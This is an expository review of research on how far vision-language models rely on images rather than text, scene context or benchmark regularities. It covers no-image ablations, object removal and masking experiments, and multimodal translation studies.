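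### A text-only model that beat radiologists

To test how well a model can answer benchmark questions from their wording alone, Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small text-only language model with about 3 billion parameters, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, with the images removed. ReXVQA contains about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. The questions cover, for example, whether a finding is present, where it is and which disease would explain it.

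Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training probably did not include the benchmark's questions. Asadi and colleagues tested the trained model on the public test set and on a private set that the benchmark's developers held back. On the private set, it outperformed the radiologists and all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison.

ReXVQA's questions and answer options contain enough regularities for a model to reach the top score without an X-ray, so a top score can't show that a model reads X-rays well. Keeping the test questions private doesn't help if they follow the same patterns as the public ones.

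The result is much weaker evidence about the other models. The small text-only model was trained on 100,000 questions from the benchmark, so it could learn which options tend to be right. Asadi and colleagues did not give the frontier models this training. A frontier model that fully exploited the same regularities should have scored at least as well as the small one, and none did. The frontier models may have used some of these regularities, but their scores could also reflect an imperfect reading of the X-ray. The comparison with radiologists also doesn't mean that the small model knows more about chest disease, because radiologists have no reason to learn the patterns in one question set.

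### Why training might favour the text

Asadi and colleagues hypothesize that models answer mostly from language because training on pictures rewards the right answer, whatever the model used to reach it. A person would look at the picture, but if a model has a strong language prior, relying on it may be easier.

Ahmed and colleagues put a similar idea into mathematical form. They compare two models, each of them as good as it can be. The first predicts an answer A from the question Q and the image V, and its average loss is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains given both. The second ignores the image, and its average loss is H(A | Q). The difference between them is:

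H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the *conditional mutual information*, the information about the answer that the image adds to the question. Suppose 99% of the bananas in the training pictures are yellow, 1% are green, and the picture always shows which color they are. A model that uses the picture can reach a loss of zero, but one that ignores it and gives "yellow" a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of only 0.08 bits. If half the bananas were green, the lowest average loss without the picture would be 1 bit.

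This explains how a model could do well in training without using the image, but it doesn't show that trained models do this. As long as the image adds any information, the best possible model still uses it. Ahmed and colleagues therefore also claim that because the text route works well from the start of training, it leaves little error for the visual route to learn from.

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model learns from the images in its training. The researchers further trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which could already process images, on geometry problems by rewarding correct answers. One group of models trained with the real diagrams and another with plain grey images in their place. When both groups were tested with real diagrams, accuracy had risen by 23.8 percentage points in the first group and 12.5 points in the second, so about half of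 the improvement didn't require the diagrams during training. In a larger model with 7 billion parameters, the share was nearly four fifths.

The same experiment contains evidence against a strong version of the language view. The models that had trained on grey images answered about 30% of the test problems with the diagrams and only 10% without them. They had improved without seeing any diagrams in this round of training, but they still needed diagrams to answer. They may have learned to reason better about visual information they could already extract.

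Ye and colleagues then made questions that a model can't answer without the image, such as the x-coordinate of the lowest point on a plot. Training on real images raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on crowded plots from 42.5% to 87.5%. In a comparison after 30 steps, training on grey images had produced almost none of the gain that real images had. This supports the proposed cause, because the images contributed much more to learning when the text offered no other way to earn the reward.

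Ordinary training data always include the right image, so the loss never depends on what a model does when the image is missing. A model that reads every image correctly could therefore still describe an image when there is none. Ahmed and colleagues also tested a remedy that trains the model to decline to answer when the image is blank or wrong. The mirage rate fell to between 3 and 18%, though the model also refused to answer some questions about valid images. On MMStar, the rate fell from 38 to 5%, while accuracy with the proper images stayed within one point of the original model's. Such a large drop with so little change in accuracy would be surprising if mirages came mainly from an inability to use images.

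### Models released since the Mirage study

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the no-image condition on 28 models, many newer than those in the Mirage study. Its benchmark has 1,116 questions about laboratory data in chemistry, biology and materials science, such as spectra and microscope images. Experts had removed or revised questions that seemed answerable from the text alone. The table gives results for six models that received the same questions with and without the images. The last column is the share of no-image responses in which the model pointed out the missing image and did not answer.

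| Model | With images | Without images | Share of accuracy kept | Withheld an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 57% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 37% | 48.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 55% | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 35% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6% | 20.9% | 68% | 3.0% |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3% | 15.6% | 96% | 0.5% |

Accuracy fell for all 28 models, by an average of 14.5 percentage points. Together, they kept 59% of their correct answers. That share is lower than the averages in the Mirage study, but the difference is not evidence that models have improved, because the questions are different and the newer set had been checked for dependence on images.

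The share of accuracy kept also does not rank the models by how much they use images. GPT-6 Astra kept far less than Gemini 4 Argon partly because it declined to answer almost half the questions, which Han and colleagues count as wrong answers. On the questions it did not decline, Astra was right about 38% of the time without images, compared with 32% for Argon. Astra may have declined the hardest questions, but its low overall score does not prove that it has a weaker language prior. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, returned 500 empty refusals when it had the images, which lowered its score with images and so raised the share it kept.

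Some of these models have started declining to answer when the image is missing, but the behavior is far from widespread. Across all 28 models, only 9.2% of the no-image responses pointed out that the image was missing and withheld an answer. Han and colleagues warn against assuming that all the other responses were made up, because the prompt asked for an answer and the text still contained clues.

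They also examined mistakes that models made with the images available, which a no-image test can't do. In a typical model, about a fifth of the errors came mainly from what they call prior knowledge override, where the model gave a familiar scientific answer although the image showed something else. Imprecise reading of the image was more common, at about a third. Automated labellers assigned these causes from the written responses and experts reviewed them, so the proportions are judgements. The results still suggest that language can outweigh an image when the two conflict, and that poor vision accounts for more of the errors.

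### How far the claim goes

Asadi and colleagues claim that current benchmarks often can't distinguish understanding an image from inferring the answer without one. They explicitly do not claim that models never use images or that every high benchmark score is invalid, and they describe their account of the cause as an inference that needs testing. They recommend routine ablation tests, private or regularly renewed benchmarks, and reporting how much the images change a score rather than only the score itself.

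Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, draws broader conclusions from the study. In his commentary *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, he cites it as further evidence that these systems don't understand the visual world. He infers that many jobs that depend on visual understanding, such as architecture and film editing, are probably safe until entirely new techniques appear. The no-image results alone can't support this, because they measure what a model does without an image.

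Other results from the Mirage study count against such a broad reading, at least for some subjects. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro or Gemini-3-Pro had answered correctly without images. On the 428 MMMU-Pro questions that remained, the three models got 67 to 73% right when given the images, which would be very hard to explain if they were ignoring the images. On the 240 remaining microscopy questions, they got only 15 to 23% right, close to the 20% expected from random guessing among five options.

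## The view that models use the general scene more than the object asked about

No-image tests measure how well a model does on the text alone, but not which parts of an image it uses. Lan and colleagues studied this in seven open models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, InternVL3-8B, Molmo-7B and three sizes of Qwen3-VL. They damaged, covered or edited the images and left the questions unchanged. The models needed an image to do well, yet they often gave the same answer when the object they were asked about was no longer visible. Lan and colleagues concluded that the models' reliance on images is shallow, and that coarse cues from the scene are often enough for a correct answer.

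Most of the detailed tests used 300 questions from POPE, 149 of which have Yes as the right answer. Several tests also used A-OKVQA, which has multiple-choice questions that require both a picture and general knowledge, and MME, a broad set of yes-or-no questions about pictures.

### Accuracy on damaged images

Lan and colleagues blackened part of each image or mixed it with random noise. For the no-image condition, they used an all-black picture because some of the models don't accept a question without an image. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the seven models.

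| Image | POPE | A-OKVQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 94–98% | 77–90% | 79–92% |
| Half black | 85–89% | 69–79% | 71–86% |
| Three quarters black | 76–81% | 64–72% | 66–81% |
| 75% noise | 54–75% | 64–73% | 71–81% |
| No image | 50–57% | 38–51% | 50–56% |

Without an image, most models scored 50% on POPE. In a version of the test that also offered "unknown" as an answer, five of the seven never answered Yes when shown the black picture, which gives a score of about 50% when half the correct answers are No. Lan and colleagues describe the no-image scores as near chance on all three benchmarks. This is true of the two yes-or-no benchmarks, but A-OKVQA has four options per question, so its scores of 38 to 51% are well above the 25% expected from guessing.

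They base their argument mostly on the rows in between. They reason that if a model depended on fine visual detail, its accuracy should fall in proportion to the damage. Accuracy fell much less than that. With three quarters of the picture black, every model still scored at least 76% on POPE.

That expectation is too strict. The black area covered the top half and the bottom-left quarter, leaving the bottom-right quarter clear. Covering part of a photograph can hide objects but can't add any, so a model that reported only what was visible would keep all its correct No answers. Lan and colleagues' results for the version with "unknown" fit this pattern. With three quarters of the image black, six of the models got 94 to 99% of the No questions right, but only 58 to 67% of the Yes questions, compared with 92 to 97% on intact images. They lost about a third of their correct Yes answers, a larger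 loss than the overall accuracy suggests. They may have kept the other two thirds because the object extended into the visible quarter or because the scene suggested it, and damaging the image as a whole can't show which.

The "unknown" option was meant to test whether models can detect a lack of evidence. Six of the seven never chose it for the black picture, and InternVL3 chose it 11% of the time. Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are poor at expressing uncertainty, but "no" is a reasonable answer to "Is there a dog in the image?" when the image is entirely black. Heavy noise is a fairer test because it could hide an object. Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" for 81% of questions about the noise images and Gemma-3 for 78%, while four of the other models chose it for 3% or fewer. Some models can therefore detect that an image is too poor to judge, at least when the prompt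 offers "unknown" as an answer.

Free descriptions were also fairly robust to masking. On AMBER, a benchmark that asks for a description of a picture, Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned 48% of the annotated content with the intact image and 37% with three quarters of the image blacked out. The share of mentioned objects that were not in the original picture rose only from 7% to 10%, compared with 77% when the model was given no image. The yes-or-no format is therefore not the only reason the scores are stable, though large objects that remain partly visible could explain some of the stability here too.

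### Why dropping tokens at random is a weak test

The study began with the finding, mentioned earlier, that deleting up to 75% of the image tokens at random had surprisingly little effect. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3 did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens missing than with all of them present. These results suggest that the models don't need much of the image, but they are weaker evidence than the experiments on the image itself.

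One reason is that the deletion took place after the vision encoder, when the remaining tokens may already carry information from the deleted ones. Lan and colleagues point out, however, that their later experiments, which alter the picture before it enters the encoder, led to similar results. (They also found that vectors from different parts of the picture become more alike in the encoder's deeper layers, which they offer as a possible explanation for the models' behaviour.)

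Random deletion also rarely removes an object completely. Suppose an object covers 8% of a picture, or about 46 of the 576 image tokens in LLaVA-1.5. Deleting three quarters of all tokens at random leaves about 12 of those 46, scattered across the object. The model receives something like a coarse version of the picture, which may be enough to tell whether it contains a bus.

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) compared random and targeted removal. They asked InternVL3.5-8B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 to list the objects in photographs after replacing some of the image tokens with an average token. The table shows how often the models listed a given object.

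| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 65% | 83% |
| 48% of all tokens, at random | 55% | 61% | 82% |
| The object's tokens (about 8 to 13%) | 19% | 31% | 33% |
| The object's tokens and a one-token border | 11% | 15% | 24% |

Replacing a few tokens in the right place did far more harm than replacing almost half of them at random. If the encoder had spread each object's details evenly over the whole image, the location of the replaced tokens would hardly have mattered. An earlier study, *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), likewise found that removing an object's tokens made a model significantly worse at identifying it.

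However, these results make the object look more important than it would in an ordinary set of photographs. Schaumlöffel and colleagues wanted to study objects that models couldn't infer from the scene, so they excluded any that a model still reported after an image editor had removed them. After all their filtering, 2,248 of 6,403 objects remained. The experiment shows that random token dropping is a poor test of whether an object matters, but it can't show how often the scene alone would have been enough for a model to report the object.

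Some individual tokens may also summarise the scene. According to *DAMRO* (2024), a study of why models report objects that aren't there, a few encoder tokens carry a large amount of information about the picture. This information is often wrong because it tends to suggest objects that usually appear together. If random deletion leaves a few of these tokens in place, they may support a plausible answer about a typical scene.

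### Removing only the object

Lan and colleagues tested the role of the object itself with region ablation on POPE questions whose right answer is Yes. GPT-5 extracted the object's name from the question, a detector drew a box around the object in the picture, and another model traced its outline. They then blackened either the object's exact pixels or the entire box. In a third test, they had an image editor replace the object with an unrelated one and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. They checked these replacements by hand and kept the 117 usable images. The table shows how often each model still said the original object was present.

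| Model | Intact image | Object's pixels black | Whole box black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Molmo-7B | 94% | 67% | 46% | not tested |

Blackening exactly the object's pixels leaves its silhouette, which could be why most models still said Yes at least 80% of the time (second column of figures). A black shape with a long neck and four thin legs is good evidence of a giraffe, and a model that says Yes to it is using the image well. Blackening the box removes the silhouette and some of the immediate surroundings, and the Yes rate then fell by a further 10 to 31 points. Lan and colleagues attribute this drop to the loss of local context,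 but the loss of the silhouette could also explain much of it.

Even a black box doesn't make No the right answer, because the box may be hiding the object. In these images, the object was there before the experimenters covered it. If a black rectangle covers the middle of a dining room, with chairs on all sides, a person might well say that there is a table in the picture. Lan and colleagues count a lower Yes rate as better in these conditions, so they treat this sensible guess as a failure.

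Replacing the object deals with most of this objection. No black area remains that could hide the object, something else is visible in its place, and the right answer is now No. Compared with the black box, replacement lowered the Yes rate from 74% to 35% for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 84% to 34% for Qwen3-VL-8B. So when these two models answered Yes to a black box, they were often treating it as something that might conceal the object. The rate fell by only 8 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 9 points for Gemma-3, so their Yes answers seem to have come mainly from the scene. With 117 images, each replacement rate has a margin of error of up to about nine points, so small differences between models mean little.

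A general tendency to say Yes doesn't explain these mistakes. On ordinary POPE questions about absent objects, in the version with "unknown", five of these six models wrongly said Yes to 1 to 4% of questions and Gemma-3 to 12%. After a replacement, the same models were wrong in 27 to 63% of cases. The replacement test asks about an object that had been in the image and probably suited its surroundings, while the absent object in an ordinary POPE question may have little to do with the scene.

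Schaumlöffel and colleagues had similar results with a cleaner removal method. They erased the object and filled the gap with realistic background, which left neither a silhouette nor an obstruction. When asked whether the object was in the image, their three models still answered Yes in 56 to 70% of cases. When asked to list the objects in the image, the models included the missing one in only 27 to 45% of cases. So the scene leads models to report missing objects, but naming the object in the question makes the error considerably more common.

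The effect also depends on the benchmark. On MME, the models said Yes to 74 to 85% of these questions when the images were intact, but to only 20 to 45% when the box was black. MME asks about presence but also about properties such as colour and position, and a car's surroundings may give little indication of its colour. POPE asks only whether an object is there, which is the kind of question that is easiest to answer from a typical scene.

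### The margin behind the answer

To detect losses of confidence that the Yes rates miss, Lan and colleagues used the gap in log-probabilities at the first word of the answer, which they call the *decision margin*:

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

A positive margin means the model gives Yes a higher probability than No, and a margin of zero means it gives them the same probability. Because the margins are natural logarithms, a margin of 1 means Yes is about 2.7 times as probable as No, and a margin of 2 means about 7.4 times. The supplement by Lan and colleagues gives the following figures for the 149 Yes questions but doesn't name the model. The last column converts the median margin into a ratio.

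| Image | Mean margin | Median margin | p(yes) / p(no) at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4.56 | 5.13 | 168 |
| Object's pixels black | 2.20 | 2.44 | 11 |
| Whole box black | 1.14 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| Object replaced | 1.05 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| No image | −0.14 | 0.00 | 1 |

Blackening the object's pixels lowered the margin in 86% of images. In the median case, the answer was still Yes, but Yes fell from 168 times as probable as No to 11 times as probable.

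These figures count against the view that the scene matters more than the object. Removing the whole image lowered the margin by about 4.7 on average. Blackening only the object's pixels accounted for half of that loss, and blackening its box accounted for almost three quarters. The rest of the scene contributed only the remaining quarter, but that was often enough for a Yes, because any margin above zero produces one. The scene can therefore be enough for a Yes even though the object contributes more when it is visible.

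The comparison is limited because a model that is already nearly certain can't become much more certain, and because the box contains some of the surroundings as well as the object. The experiments also remove the object and keep the scene, but never the reverse, so they show how well a model does with the scene alone but not with the object alone.

Lan and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on a choice between Yes and No. They asked the models to list likely objects in the 117 images and checked how highly the target ranked among all possible first tokens of the reply. Its median rank was 85 with the original image and 458 after the replacement. They infer from the low rank in the original image that the models represent the object weakly even when it is visible. This goes too far, because a list can begin with any object in the picture, or with a word that doesn't name an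 object. The change between the two images is more informative. Replacing the object made its name about five times less probable, so its pixels had a clear effect on what the models were likely to write.

### When the scene is missing or misleading

*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* tests the reverse condition by comparing how well models name an object in a full photograph and against a blank background. LLaVA-1.5 was right 62% of the time with the full scene and 71% with the object alone, so for this model and task, the background hurt accuracy more than it helped. The second model in the study, an InternVL model, behaved differently. The LLaVA-1.5 result is therefore a counterexample to the general rule that models rely on the scene, but it is not evidence for the opposite rule.

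Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, varied how clear an object was and how well it suited the scene. They took photographs of ordinary places and replaced one object with others of similar real-world size, so an office desk might have a large piece of ham in place of a laptop. They then asked six models to name the object at a given position, sometimes with noise over the object, the surroundings or both.

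When an object didn't suit the scene, adding noise to the surroundings steadily improved accuracy, so the intact surroundings had been misleading the models. In a closer analysis of LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, the model's correct answers followed the object when it was clear and hardly changed if the surroundings were noisy. When noise obscured the object, the correct answers moved closer in meaning to the type of scene. Merlo and colleagues describe this as an adaptive use of context. All the occlusion tests by Lan and colleagues make the object hard or impossible to see, so they test the models only when the scene should matter most.

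Merlo and colleagues cite research showing that expectations about a scene also strongly influence how people recognise objects. They also cite a 2025 study by Junker and Zarrieß in which the scene affected how models described ambiguous tangram shapes, though less than it affected people's descriptions. Using the scene is therefore not in itself a sign of poor vision, but it becomes a problem when it outweighs clear evidence about the object.

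Suppose a ball is nine times as likely to be present as absent in a picture of a baseball field. If the relevant pixels are unclear, and only three times as likely without a ball as with one, the combined odds are still 3 to 1 in favour of a ball. If the pixels are clear, and 100 times as likely without a ball, the odds are about 11 to 1 against. A model that answers Yes when there is no ball may therefore have sensibly combined weak evidence with a strong expectation, or it may have given clear evidence too little weight.

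Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, studied cases in which what a scene suggests conflicts with what the image contains. They changed the object asked about in 50 POPE questions but kept the images and the correct answers. For a photograph of a baseball field, they asked about a vehicle in the background instead of a bat. For a field with a cow, they asked about an absent sheep instead of an absent truck. Four models, including GPT-5, answered 96 to 100% of the original questions correctly but only 56 to 60% of the new ones, barely better than chance.

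Li and colleagues attribute this collapse purely to the mismatch between object and scene because the images were identical, but the questions asked about different objects, and an unexpected object in the background is often smaller or less distinct than the main subject of a photograph. Their full benchmark of 2,000 questions has the same problem, because its Yes questions ask only about objects that take up less of the picture than the median object. The best of 18 models, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed objects and false reports. The models make many more errors when the scene suggests the wrong answer, but the study does not show how many of those errors a clearer view of the object would prevent.

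### Which evidence models use to judge size

Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ill-Posed by Design* that object presence is a poor subject for ablation because several cues often support the same answer. They instead ask models to estimate an object's size in centimetres from one photograph. No single cue can settle this, because a small microwave nearby and a large one further away can look the same. A model has to combine learned information about microwaves with cues in the picture.

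The researchers photographed 70 cluttered scenes, measured the objects in them with a tape measure, and wrote 331 questions about the objects' sizes. Twelve open models with 3 to 397 billion parameters answered the questions, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the true size. In the altered images, a plain grey fill covered everything except the part the model was supposed to use. The table gives the accuracy of five models.

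| Model | No image | Full scene | Object only | Object and a thin border | A different object only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25% | 30% | 24% | 25% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21% | 31% | 33% | 32% | 11% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 19% | 20% | 25% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13% | 21% | 14% | 18% | 4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 11% | 16% | 11% | 17% | 5% |

The most consistent result was that models were less accurate when the picture showed only another object from the same scene than when it showed the correct object. Accuracy was reliably lower for 8 of the 12 models, by as much as 20 points. Both conditions have the same grey fill, so the fill is unlikely to explain the difference.

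The surroundings mattered less consistently. A 50-pixel border around the object reliably helped 5 of the 12 models. Four models, including Qwen3-VL-235B, did better with the object alone than with the full scene, and the other eight did worse. Some of those losses may come from the grey fill, since Qwen3.5-397B scored 25% with no image and 5% with a plain grey one.

Meivar and colleagues also bent the pictures as a wide-angle lens would, which disturbs the perspective lines that could help a person judge distance and therefore size. Only one model was reliably worse with both kinds of distortion they tried. When they enlarged the object in the picture by 40%, the typical estimate did not change for any of the twelve models. The models seem to have recognised the object and given a familiar size for that kind of thing, adjusted somewhat for what was next to it.

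That strategy does fairly well, which is why the text alone is hard to beat. ChatGPT 5.5 got 37% of the questions right without any image. That is more than any open model got with the full scene, and close to the 39% scored by the one person who tried the task. This result supports the language view and counts equally against the scene view.

Training on the task also did not teach the models to use the scene's geometry. Meivar and colleagues trained three of the smaller models further on size questions, and the accuracy of the weakest rose from 6% to about 18%. The gains came from better use of the object's identity, its immediate surroundings and knowledge of typical sizes, and none of the models became more sensitive to perspective.

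## Masking words to see whether the image fills the gap

When a model scores well without the image, the text alone may be enough to answer, or the model may be unable to make much use of images. Removing words from the text can help distinguish these explanations. If the text made the image redundant, the image should help more as words are removed, whereas a model that can't use images should do no better with one, however few words remain.

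Researchers first ran this test on machine translation of captions, in which a system receives a photograph with its English caption and translates the caption into another language. The hidden words are masked rather than ablated, because the system still has to translate them. Most of this work used Multi30K, which adds German, French and Czech translations to captions from Flickr30K, the photo collection that Frank and colleagues later used.

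### Wrong photographs, complete captions

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Translation*, Elliott (2018) left 1,014 captions complete and shuffled the photographs among them. Elliott then compared the translations that three English-to-German systems produced with the right and the wrong picture. The scores use Meteor, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation. The wrong-picture scores are averages over five shuffles.

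| How the picture enters the system | Right picture | Wrong picture |
|---|---|---|
| It rescales the vectors for the German words | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| It sets the starting state of the network that writes the translation | 57.0 | 56.8 |
| The network attends to different parts of it at each word | 55.0 | 53.3 |

The right picture significantly improved the Meteor scores of the last two systems. Elliott also compared the probability each system gave to the reference translation, and the right picture improved this for the rescaling and attention systems. Only the attention system was sensitive to the picture on both measures. It had the lowest Meteor score of the three even with the right pictures, so greater use of the picture did not coincide with better translation.

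The captions could explain such small effects. Translators had written the German versions without seeing the photographs, and in an earlier study only 13% of the German test translations needed a correction to fit the picture. Elliott named both the data and the design of the systems as possible causes, but the experiment couldn't separate their effects.

### Removing words from the caption

Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2019), in *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation*, suspected that the captions in Multi30K are so short, simple and repetitive that systems have little need for the pictures. They replaced some of the English words with a placeholder and compared a text-only system with three multimodal versions of it. One experiment hid colour words, another hid the main nouns of phrases that refer to something visible, and a third hid everything after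 the first few words of each caption. The table gives Meteor scores for translation into French by the text-only system and by a multimodal system that uses attention. The last column shows how the multimodal system's score changed when it received the wrong pictures.

| English words hidden | Text only | With picture | Gain | Effect of wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 70.9 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
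| Colour words (3% of words) | 68.4 | 68.8 | 0.4 | not reported |
| Nouns for visible things (26%) | 50.5 | 54.7 | 4.2 | −9.7 |
| All after the twelfth word | 63.9 | 64.5 | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| All after the sixth word | 39.6 | 42.2 | 2.6 | −5.5 |
| All after the fourth word | 28.6 | 32.3 | 3.7 | −6.4 |

(The noun experiment used a different test set, on which the text-only system scored 75.9 with complete captions.)

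With complete captions, the gain was not statistically significant. It grew as the captions got shorter, and reached about 7 points when every word was hidden and only the sentence length remained. The overall gain for colours was small partly because few captions mention one. In the 247 test captions that do, the attention systems got 44.5% of the colours right, compared with 32.5% for the text-only system.

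The picture made up for only part of the missing text. Hiding the nouns lowered the text-only system's score by about 25 points, and adding the picture restored 4.2 of them, or about a sixth. Even with the picture, the attention systems got more than half of the hidden colours wrong. When nouns were hidden, the picture helped less in German (up to 2.7 points) and Czech (up to 1.7).

Caglayan and colleagues also trained a version of the attention system on wrong pictures from the start. It scored about the same as the text-only system, whether captions were complete or shortened. Because it had the same additional parameters as the ordinary version, the ordinary version's gains came from what the pictures showed.

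The training captions for these systems had the same kinds of gaps as the test captions. The experiments therefore show that a system can learn to use pictures when the text is incomplete, but not that a system trained on complete text will use the picture when a word is missing. In one example, a caption contained the typing error "song" for "son". The multimodal system trained on complete captions translated "song", although it had the photograph. The one trained with hidden nouns wrote the French word for "child".

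### Why pictures seemed to help with complete captions

Many multimodal translation systems had nevertheless reported small improvements on complete captions. To find out where these came from, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, built a system with a gate that controls how much of the picture reaches the translation:

combined representation = text representation + Λ × picture representation

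The system computes the gate Λ, a set of numbers between 0 and 1, from the text and the picture. During training, the average of these numbers started above 0.5 and fell to almost zero. On the test captions it was never above about 10⁻¹⁴, so the picture had practically no influence on the translations. Yet on the main German test, the system scored 41.96 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 41.02 for a text-only system.

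Wu and colleagues then trained the same system with random numbers in place of the picture's features, and it scored 41.53. Across three designs, three test sets and two languages, the systems with pictures beat the text-only system in 14 of 18 comparisons, and those with random numbers beat it in 13. Wu and colleagues propose that irrelevant input during training acts as regularisation, making a network less likely to memorise its examples. When they tuned weight decay, a standard regularisation method, a text-only system did about as well as the multimodal ones.

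Random numbers no longer raised the score when the captions were incomplete. Wu and colleagues masked common words other than stop-words, about 45% of all tokens. The text-only system then scored 11.39, while the gated system scored 14.79 with pictures and 11.40 with random numbers. This agrees with the earlier word-removal results. It also means that a small improvement on complete captions is not evidence that a system uses the picture.

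A gate value of almost zero rules out any real influence, but a larger value doesn't show that the influence is useful. With masked captions, the gate averaged 0.047 for pictures and 0.032 for random numbers, although only the pictures improved the translations.

### Which word is hidden

The result of a masking test also depends on which words the experimenter hides, as the earlier figures for LXMERT showed. Caglayan and colleagues hid three words in one caption: "a young ___ in ___ holding a tennis ___". The text-only system described a young boy in blue with a tennis racket, while the system that had the picture correctly described a young woman in white. Both got the racket right because it is easy to guess from the word "tennis".

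LXMERT's training procedure masks each token at random with a probability of 15%. Many of the captions and questions it trains on are short, and a sentence of seven tokens has a 32% chance (0.85⁷) of having no token masked. Bitton and colleagues found that 36% of the sentences had no masked token, so those sentences did not train the model to predict words from the image.

Bitton and colleagues measured how much a word depends on the picture by subtracting the model's loss with the picture from its loss without it. The table shows this difference for three words in the caption "A person performs a stunt jump on a motorcycle", hidden one at a time. The figures for "motorcycle" come from LXMERT, converted to probabilities and bits. Those for "jump" and "on" are made up for illustration.

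| Hidden word | Probability without picture | Probability with picture | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| motorcycle | 0.02 | 0.78 | 5.4 bits |
| jump | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.0 bit |
| on | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.1 bits |

The picture would look almost irrelevant to this caption if only words like "on" were hidden, but essential if only words like "motorcycle" were.

Across LXMERT's held-out data, object words depended most on the picture, while stop-words and punctuation depended on it least. Object words that named something in the picture depended on it more than those that didn't. In the question "Is there a tiger in the image?", for example, a picture with no tiger can't help the model choose "tiger" over any other absent animal. In a related study, *Generating captions without looking beyond objects*, Heuer and Monz (2016) gave a language model only a set of nouns and found that it could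 write captions about as well as systems that had the picture, judged by overlap with human captions.

Stop-words also depend somewhat on the picture, though. Bitton and colleagues report the exponential of the average loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Without the picture, it rose from 9.4 to 38.7 for content words and from 1.5 to 2.9 for stop-words and punctuation, even though the correct stop-word or punctuation token was almost always still among the top five. Some of this increase may come from running the model in an unfamiliar way. But in *Multimodal Shannon Game with Images* (2023), people guessing the next word of a sentence also did worst without an image on every class of word, including determiners such as "a" and "the". The image may help with determiners by showing whether there is one object or several.

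The class of a word is therefore only a rough guide to whether the image helps predict it. The image helps when it shows something that the remaining words don't already reveal. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) gives an example from a story told with pictures. The pictures made "hut" much easier to predict, but "sleeping" stayed hard because no picture clearly showed it.

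Which words are masked in training also affects what a model learns. Bitton and colleagues trained versions of LXMERT with different kinds of words masked, then asked them to complete "A photo of a ___". For a version trained with mostly content words masked, an average of 18% of the top five predictions named something in the picture, compared with 10% for the published model, which had trained on twice as much data for almost three times as many passes. A version trained with only the names of objects masked had the correct stop-word in its top five predictions 4% of the time, against 98% with ordinary masking, but was slightly better at answering questions about pictures.

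### Hiding the verb

Verbs are a harder case, because a picture shows an action less directly than an object. In *Beyond Image-Text Matching*, Beňová, Košecká and colleagues (2024) tested verbs with a method they call *guided masking*. They hid the verb in a caption such as "A person walking on a trail" and checked whether the right verb, in any tense, was among the model's five most likely words. They then removed the caption's subject from the picture, along with every region that overlapped it, and finally the whole picture.

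The main test used 11,571 matching caption-image pairs from SVO-Probes, a dataset built from combinations of a subject, a verb and an object.

| Model | Full picture | Subject removed | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 73.9% | 71.5% | 62.9% |
| LXMERT | 74.6% | 71.6% | 59.6% |
| UNITER | 74.4% | 72.2% | 62.5% |
| VisualBERT | 74.3% | 72.2% | 59.9% |

The picture added 11 to 15 percentage points, and removing the subject reduced that gain by only 2 to 3 points. The other regions may have been enough to suggest the action, as a trail suggests walking. The removal may also have missed the subject in some pictures, since it relied on the object detector's labels to find it. On human-written captions for MSCOCO photographs, the picture added less, 5 to 9 points.

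Most of the correct predictions didn't require the picture. BERT got 36.1% of the SVO-Probes verbs right, far fewer than the multimodal models did without pictures. Beňová and colleagues suggest that this gap comes from the multimodal models' further training on captions. The combinations in SVO-Probes came from the same collection of web captions, Conceptual Captions. A version of BERT with the same caption training, like the one in the original ablation study, would have tested this explanation.

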